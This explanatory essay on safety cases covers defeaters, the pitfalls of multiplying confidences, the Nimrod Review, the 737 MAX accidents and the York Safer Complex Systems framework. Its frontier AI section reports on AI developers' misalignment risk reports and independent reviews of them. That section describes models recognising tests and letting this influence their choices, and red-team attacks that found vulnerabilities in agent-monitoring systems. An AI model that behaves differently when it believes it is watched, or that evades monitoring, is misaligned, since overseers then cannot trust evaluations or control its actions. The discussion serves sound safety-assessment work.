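A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. Safety engineers took the term from the philosopher John Pollock. There could be several kinds of defeater for Claim 4. Trial drives might contradict the claim itself, for example if the detector missed several people carrying umbrellas. The evidence might be unsound because the people who labelled the recordings missed the same people in shadow as the network did. Or the evidence might be sound but fail to support the claim, because all the recordings were made in summer and the shuttle will also run in winter.

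The team writing the safety case records each defeater next to the claim it threatens, then answers it with evidence, changes the design or narrows the claim. For the winter problem, for instance, they might collect new recordings or suspend the service from November to March. If they can do none of these, the doubt stays in the document for the regulator to see.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University built a method called eliminative argumentation on this idea. They express confidence as the number of identified doubts that the team writing the safety case has removed, so "2|3" means two out of three. This avoids inventing a probability, but it counts trivial and grave doubts equally, and a team that thinks of few doubts can easily get a perfect score. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby instead require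 the team to look for every credible defeater and either resolve it or justify accepting the risk it leaves. How well this works depends on how thoroughly the team looks.

### Why multiplying confidences can mislead

Regulators often want a number, and an obvious way to get one is to estimate confidence in each claim and multiply. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. The product is

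0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

This is right only if the doubts are independent. If the only serious doubt is whether one set of recordings represents the route, and all ten claims depend on those recordings, then the claims are either all true or all false, and the assessor can be 95% confident that all ten are true. If no two claims could be false together, that confidence falls to 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50%. The same ten judgements are therefore consistent with any overall confidence from 50% to 95%.

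The product also depends on how the authors divided the argument. If they split each claim in two and the assessor again gives every part 95%, the product falls to 36%, although nothing about the shuttle has changed.

Multiplication is more dangerous when it makes a case look too strong. Suppose road tests and a simulation each support claim 3, and each leaves 10% doubt. Multiplying the doubts gives 1%, but if the tests and the simulation both rely on the same mistaken assumption about how pedestrians behave, the combined doubt may be close to 10%, just as a shared cause can disable both cooling pumps.

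Assessors can also confuse a failure rate with their confidence in it. Someone who is 95% confident that the shuttle fails to stop in at most one in 50,000 encounters has left 5% unexplained. In the worst case, where it always fails if the claim is false, the probability of failure in the next encounter is

0.95 × 0.00002 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

Nobody expects a tested shuttle to fail every time, so the true figure is surely lower. But doubt about the argument can easily matter more than the small probability of failure it gives.

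In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case. They constructed examples in which the techniques gave implausible results, and found little evidence that any of the techniques would be trustworthy in practice. None of the calculations allows for a claim that nobody thought to include. An assessor does better to state the few doubts that matter most and what would happen if each proved justified.

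### Cases that change with operating data

A safety case for a conventional machine can stay much the same until engineers change the design. Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI systems are less stable, because developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training, and because a company that builds on another firm's model may see it change without notice. After such a change, the company's earlier test results may describe a version of the model that no longer exists.

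A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements from the system in use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. An indicator for claim 4 could be the share of encounters in which the detector reported a person too late. If the shuttle has 20,000 encounters in its first months, the claimed limit of one in 1,000 allows about 20 late reports. Suppose the operator finds 38. At that rate, the chance of seeing 38 or more would be about one in 5,000, so the operator should treat the claim as false and slow the shuttle down or withdraw it.

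Finding the 38 is harder than counting them. The operator can search recordings for people the detector picked up only at close range and people only the scanner picked up. But someone who was missed by both devices and stepped aside in time might not appear in either record. The indicator therefore gives a minimum for the number of misses, so a low value is weaker evidence of safety than a high value is of danger.

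Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after each round of testing, a separate tool with which regulators or accredited third parties check it, and a registry of approved versions. Automatic updating would save a great deal of clerical work, but it should not extend to the argument itself, because a new test result can be filed under the right claim and still not support it. Under commercial pressure, a company could also respond to a bad indicator reading by relaxing the threshold, a form of the drift that Rasmussen described. Such changes are easier to notice if earlier versions are kept where outsiders can read them.

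### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the conditions for the accident through modifications over about twenty years, from the original duct to the permanent refuelling equipment.

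BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence a few years before, and it should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed the work over. People throughout the project assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

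Leveson generalised the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

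Independent review, the remedy usually proposed for flawed safety cases, helps only if reviewers have the time and access to do the work and are free to disappoint the people who hired them. The Nimrod case had an independent reviewer, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed BAE's work without reading the reports.

A second remedy is to assign the search for counter-evidence. A company can ask a separate team to find defeaters and judge the team by the quality of what it finds. Leveson recommends something close to this. If capable people try hard to show that a shuttle is unsafe and fail, their record of what they tried is among the best evidence a safety case could contain. The order of work matters more than the form of the document, because a team that starts from the conclusion that the system is safe will search less widely.

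Authors can also start from a structured hazard analysis such as STPA, so that they have to address a list of dangers compiled without regard to the available evidence. STPA might have missed the danger in the Nimrod, where a fuel path ended near a hot duct, because diagrams of commands and feedback usually leave out physical closeness. An inspection of the aircraft by a sceptical engineer might have worked better.

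Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them shorter, and involve the people who operate the equipment more. Leveson is right about the bias, but it comes largely from manufacturers' wish to get their systems approved, which they have under any kind of regulation. Critics can at least challenge specific claims when the argument is written down.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

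AI companies have begun to write arguments of this kind about their most capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed this argument and several successors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

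Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The section's argument has eight main claims. Some are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about the surrounding system of monitoring, code review and restricted access, which Anthropic expects to prevent most catastrophic harm if a model misbehaves. Another claim is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, which corresponds to claim 2 for the shuttle. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". The post adds that the company revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automated filters.

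METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

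METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model having been used for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model could not automate research. The argument was based partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. A regulator who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed how poorly the argument supported its conclusion.

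An argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited also holds only while they stay limited. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and expect developers to need other arguments as models improve, such as that safeguards would contain a misbehaving model or that the model can be trusted. By November, METR still rated the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models as low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

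A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This possibility is a defeater for the step from test results to behaviour in use. Anthropic used tools that read the internal state of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

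The same doubt makes it risky to add up separate lines of argument. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, two of them worded only as "somewhat unlikely". The four claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately corrupted training, the training process and an alignment assessment. As an invented example, suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If they failed independently, all four would miss it in 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of cases. But if one in five of these models could deceive every check, and each check still missed 30% overall, all four would miss about 20%. Full independence is unlikely, because experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on how models behave under examination.

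Outsiders have tested the safeguards more directly. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both. The Nimrod project lacked this kind of active search for counter-evidence. A company can repair the weaknesses the attackers find, but it cannot tell how many more they would have found with more time.

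Access to evidence remains a problem. The October review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its systems as employees that month. The reviewers saw far more than before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore still had to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

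Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is not ready for routine auditing, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An inspector of the invented shuttle could count late detections and find claim 4 false. An auditor has much less to check when a company claims that some kind of misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and even finding a case of it would not prove the claim wrong.

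## The Safer Complex Systems framework

A safety case needs an owner who can change the system if the argument fails. Road traffic has no such owner, nor does the network of factories, shippers and hospitals that supplies medical masks. In December 2019 Engineering X, a collaboration founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, commissioned a study of complex systems with and without owners. John McDermid, Simon Burton, Philip Garnett and Rob Weaver of the University of York carried it out. They wanted their framework to give engineers, managers, regulators and lay people in different industries a common set of headings for discussing how such systems fail.

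### Six elements and three layers

The framework centres on a chain of three elements. Causes of complexity, such as fast technical change, have consequences, such as regulations that lag behind the technology, which can lead to systemic failures. McDermid and colleagues compare this chain to the sequence of fault, error and failure, except that theirs begins with complexity instead of a fault. They warn that its links are subtler than simple cause and effect. Two more elements, design-time controls and operation-time controls, can interrupt the chain. The sixth element, exacerbating factors, covers whatever weakens the controls or adds to the complexity. The team likens these factors to common-cause failures.

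Each element has entries at three layers. The governance layer covers laws, standards and regulators. The management layer covers the organisations that design, run and maintain systems. The task and technical layer covers the equipment and the people who work with it. Rasmussen's levels of control, from lawmakers down to operators, inspired this division.

| Element | Governance | Management | Task and technical |
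|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | A ship that can sail with a crew, by remote control or by itself comes under several sets of rules | Old software remains in an air traffic system that has grown around it | A driverless car has to cope with whatever enters the street |
| Consequences | Companies plan to fly craft in the stratosphere before anyone has written rules for them | A road test of a driverless car puts pedestrians at risk without their knowledge | Doctors are slow to recognise sepsis |
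| Systemic failures | Contaminated beansprouts pass the required tests and enter the food supply | Nobody anticipates the fire risk from new cladding on a tower block | An airliner's software treats the aircraft as still flying after it has landed |
| Design-time controls | A standards body publishes a provisional specification within about a year | Engineers record the reasons for their design decisions | An independent assessor examines the design |
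| Operation-time controls | A regulator warns every operator about a faulty part | A company compares the running system with a computer model of it | Staff rehearse emergencies |
| Exacerbating factors | Countries do not coordinate their rules, so Eurostar trains carry three signalling systems | Many workers on a building site are self-employed, which makes a shared safety culture harder to build | Events that seemed independent turn out to occur together |

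A failure at one layer can act as a fault at the next. If regulators control spare parts poorly, for example, an airline's managers may not know where a part came from, and a mechanic may fit a bad one.

Like the York framework, STPA covers everything from the regulator down to the machine, but it also gives the analyst questions to ask about each command. The York framework provides only headings, so users have to come up with their own questions. Some of the headings overlap. The team lists "accountability mismatch", where the law leaves nobody answerable for a failure, as both a consequence of complexity and a systemic failure, with the same definition. This is a weakness in a scheme intended as a common vocabulary, because two users can file the same fact in different places.

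### Kinds of systemic failure

Engineers analysing a single function can work from a short list of ways it can fail. The function may be absent when needed, present when it should not be, or wrong. McDermid and colleagues knew of no such list for systemic failures, so they wrote one. They expect to revise this list more than any other part of the framework.

| Layer | Systemic failure | Meaning |
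|---|---|---|
| Governance | Inappropriate deployment decision | A harmful system goes into use, or a beneficial one does not |
| Governance | Inadequate regulatory control | Regulators let an unsafe design enter or stay in service |
| Management | Accountability mismatch | Nobody responsible for the system has to answer for its failures |
| Management | Inequitable risk distribution | Some groups bear an unfair share of the risk |
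| Management | Unanticipated risks | The system poses a risk that its developers did not foresee |
| Task and technical | Model mismatch | The system's model of the world differs from that of its operators, its designers or another system |
| Task and technical | Authority mismatch | The people responsible for keeping the system safe lack the power to do so |
| Task and technical | Decision mismatch | A decision suits the available data but is unsafe in the full situation |

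Crashes of the British Army's Watchkeeper drone helped prompt the framework and illustrate model mismatch. Watchkeeper had crashed five times, a far higher loss rate than its safety analysis predicted. The drone did not behave as its designers had modelled it, and the ground crew's training and documents did not help them understand what it was doing. Frequent warnings added to their workload. Every controller's model lags a little behind events, so the team counts a mismatch only if it is large enough to affect safety.

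The team also suggests dividing model mismatch further, into models that omit a fact needed for a safe decision, models that lag too far behind events, and models that contradict the one an operator or a neighbouring system is using. Analysts could use these categories as guidewords, like those in a HAZOP. "Unanticipated risks" is much less useful as a guideword because it can describe an accident afterwards but gives an analyst nothing to look for in a design.

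A systemic failure may harm only some of the people who depend on a system. McDermid and colleagues cite a newspaper analysis from April 2020, which found that ethnic minorities made up 20% of the British health service workforce but 68% of the health service professionals who had died of COVID-19. A single death rate for all staff would not have shown this difference, though the figures do not establish its cause.

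### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a new version of an airliner that US regulators had first certified in 1967.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

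McDermid and colleagues took their account of the accidents from the preliminary findings of a US House of Representatives committee, and drew no conclusions of their own because investigations were still going on. McDermid (2023) later applied the whole framework to the accidents in a set of lecture slides, *Identifying and Addressing Challenges for Safe and Secure Complex Systems*. The table pairs his labels with events from the earlier account that fit them.

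| Element | McDermid's labels | Matching events |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Risk perception; diverse parties in design and operation; human-system interaction | Boeing, the regulator, airlines and pilots all had a part in safety, but most pilots did not know that MCAS existed |
| Consequences | Gaps in accountability; competing objectives; semantic gap | Boeing employees checked designs on the regulator's behalf; Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction |
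| Systemic failures | Inadequate regulatory control; unanticipated risks; model mismatch | The regulator let the MAX keep flying after the first crash; Boeing had not classed MCAS as safety-critical |
| Design-time controls (ineffective) | Risk and change management; redundancy | MCAS relied on a single sensor |
| Operation-time controls (ineffective) | Incident and accident analysis | The second crash followed the first by less than five months |
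| Exacerbating factors | Conflicts of interest; production pressure; culture of concealment | Boeing was hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo and withheld information from the regulator, airlines and pilots |

The original report gives authority mismatch, rather than model mismatch, as the failure at the task and technical layer. The pilots were responsible for the aircraft's path but had limited power to overcome MCAS and the aerodynamic forces. According to the committee, Boeing knew that pilots might have to diagnose and correct a false activation within ten seconds to avoid catastrophe. The alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

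Both labels fit, but the repairs differ. Designers can reduce a model mismatch by making the software compare readings from both sensors and by telling pilots how the software works. They can remove an authority mismatch by limiting how far the software can push the nose down, so that the pilots can always counter it. Boeing's redesign included both kinds of repair.

Complexity only partly explains these accidents. A standard FMEA covers the effects of a sensor failure, and a careful one would have exposed the reliance on one sensor. MCAS also violated Boeing's own design guidelines. The committee's findings suggest that Boeing had adequate methods but, under pressure to save time and money, did not apply them properly. The framework is useful here because it lists commercial pressure and conflicts of interest alongside the sensor, whereas a fault tree would normally leave them out. But the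 framework gives no way to judge how much each factor contributed, or which single change would have prevented the crashes.

### Systems that nobody designed

An ad hoc system forms from parts that nobody planned as a whole. The main example in McDermid and colleagues is the supply of masks and other protective equipment in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand rose around the world at once, and some emergency stocks had run down. Some contingency contracts were with overseas suppliers whose governments restricted exports or who prioritised their own countries. The US government first rejected masks made to the Chinese KN95 standard, then accepted them. Universities donated equipment, factories switched products, hospitals reused what they had, and volunteers sewed gowns.

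Nobody designed this network as a whole, so there was no design to review. The team concludes that operation-time controls are the only option for such systems, which is right for the network as a whole but too strong for its parts. A hospital can keep a larger stockpile, and a phone company can fit batteries to its masts, without knowing which emergency will require them. The team's own diagram of the mask shortage lists stockpiles and emergency contracts as design-time controls, though largely ineffective ones.

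No one can control an ad hoc system until someone notices that it exists. A regulator can forbid a planned system that is too complex to assure, much as Perrow wanted societies to forgo some technologies, but nobody asks permission to start an ad hoc system. McDermid and colleagues call for a trigger that would alert the authorities but do not say how it would work. Even once alerted, the authorities may find no one to regulate. Kemp (2020), in *Safer Complex Systems workshop 2020*, notes that regulation often assumes one responsible person or organisation. In a system made of other systems, each part may have its own managers, none committed to the safety of the whole.

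The team's best example of operational control comes from a system that did have an owner, the British air traffic company NATS. At 2.44 pm on 12 December 2014, a computer serving controllers of high-level traffic over England and Wales failed because of a software fault from the 1990s. The backup computer received the same stored inputs and failed in the same way, as Ariane 5's two navigation units had. Controllers switched to manual methods, and within 16 minutes NATS had stopped departures from London and from European airports whose flights would cross the affected airspace. The computer was working again at 3.49 pm, the last restriction ended at 8.30 pm, and NATS recorded no safety incidents.

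An inquiry credited the quick recovery to the supplier's engineers, who had immediate access to the system's logs, and to close cooperation between the companies. NATS also had checklists for the failures it anticipated, and its staff practised them. The case supports rehearsing emergencies, but it is weak evidence that operational controls can manage an ad hoc system, because a network without an owner has nobody to write the checklists or organise the practice.

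### Why the team combines methods

McDermid and colleagues do not recommend a single method of analysis, because each needs information that may be unavailable for a complex system. Fault trees and FMEA need a model of how faults spread, so they deal poorly with performance limitations. STAMP, like these older methods, needs stated objectives, which may be incomplete because of the semantic gap. The results of an analysis also hold only for the system boundary the analyst chose. Resilience engineering may help with unforeseen events, and FRAM may reveal links between functions that seem unrelated, but engineers still have to look for known faults. The team therefore wants Safety-I and Safety-II to complement each other.

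Many methods also describe a system at one moment, although it may change later. Britain's smart motorways, which let drivers use the hard shoulder as an extra lane, show how much such changes can affect safety. The trial on the M42 had emergency refuges every 500 metres and a lower speed limit on the shoulder, and injury accidents fell by more than half. As the scheme spread, the authorities allowed refuges 1.6 kilometres apart and the normal 70 mph limit, and did not consistently install equipment to detect stopped vehicles. The average distance from a random breakdown to the next refuge therefore grew from 250 metres to 800. McDermid and colleagues report a significant increase in accidents on the changed stretches, though they had too little information for a full analysis. The original safety case may have been right about the trial, but the changes needed a new analysis, whichever method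 the engineers had originally used.

The team advises choosing methods that suit the system, explaining in the safety case why they are sufficient, and relying on the judgement of experienced people. This makes sense if the methods miss different hazards, as comparisons of STPA with FMEA and HAZOP suggest. But the team gives no procedure for choosing methods and acknowledges that it is unclear which combinations suit complex systems.

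### Safer sectors and a warning

The team's own statistics count against the idea that more complex systems are bound to be more dangerous. The accident rate per flight has fallen since 1959. British road deaths fell by 35% in the ten years to June 2018, to 1,770 a year, while the software in an average car grew from about 10 million lines to more than 100 million. Progress has been uneven. Low- and middle-income countries have 54% of the world's registered vehicles but 90% of its road deaths. British hospital data cannot show a trend in safety, because staff have become more willing to report incidents.

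Some of the added complexity probably made travel safer. McDermid and colleagues attribute part of the fall in road accidents to driver assistance systems and better infrastructure. They also credit thorough accident investigation, gradual changes to proven designs, backup equipment, and operators with the training and authority to stop when something looks wrong.

The team warns that growing complexity weakens these safeguards. Manufacturers cannot improve a proven design gradually if the technology changes too fast, and lessons from old accidents may not apply to new systems. They write that we may be at a "tipping point" beyond which society cannot sustain the safety it expects. The reasoning behind this forecast is plausible, but the accident trends in the report do not show a tipping point. The team acknowledges that the 737 MAX crashes and the Grenfell Tower fire in London could be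 either outliers or early signs of one.

Annual death counts vary too much to settle the question. Deaths in scheduled air travel rose from 50 in 2017 to 514 in 2018, and the Lion Air crash caused more than a third of the 2018 deaths. Experience since the report has been mixed, even with driverless cars. In the areas where they operate, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but Apollo Go's robotaxis across Wuhan all stopped at about the same time.

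### Use of the framework since 2020

McDermid and colleagues expected the framework to develop in three stages. People would first use it to describe systems and accidents, then to assess risks before a system goes into operation, and eventually to generate material such as fault trees or parts of a safety case. They placed their own version at the first stage. To reach the second, researchers would need to work out which controls act on which causes of complexity, and add models that predict how a system will behave.

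Engineering X presented the framework to 131 participants from 20 countries at an online workshop in September 2020. Kemp reports that the participants found it very useful but noted that the team had evaluated it on only a limited range of systems. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems strategy* records that they also wanted more attention to social and cultural behaviour, more detail within the layers, and a planning stage before design. The 737 MAX supports the last request, since Boeing decided to update an old aircraft before it designed MCAS. The strategy also says that the framework was being tested and promises a report on the evidence.

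The programme then commissioned case studies. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems Case Studies* (2022) contains 18, written with the framework in mind where it was relevant. One, by Giuliano Punzo, is about the January 2011 Brisbane flood, which killed 24 people. The Wivenhoe Dam upstream had to both store water for droughts and hold back floods. After the worst drought on record, the authorities did not lower the nearly full reservoir, although forecasters gave a 75% chance of above-median rainfall. Punzo concludes that the dam's operation made the flood worse, and traces this to pressures that had built up over more than 20 years. The heading "Competing objectives" fits the dam's two purposes, but Punzo was writing after the flood, so the study does not show that the framework would have warned anyone in 2010.

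The framework has also influenced some work outside the programme. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a short guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), uses the three layers to show where managers and engineers should concentrate. It does not use the six elements or the classification of systemic failures.

None of this tests the framework, because the workshop collected opinions and the case-study authors worked for the programme that had commissioned it. In 2023 McDermid still called the framework "largely descriptive" and said it had been used only a few times, mostly after the event. In August 2026, Engineering X's web page for the programme, *Safer Complex Systems resources*, still included the 2020 workshop's call for further development and validation.

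Researchers could start by asking several people to classify the same accident independently, as they have done with CAST. McDermid changed his own label for the 737 MAX, which suggests that agreement may be limited. Finding out whether the framework helps to prevent accidents would take more work. McDermid proposes adding prompts from it to STPA. For example, analysts might be prompted to consider whether the operator can overrule a command in the time available. Researchers could then run a trial to compare the genuine hazards that analysts find in the same new design with and without the prompts.
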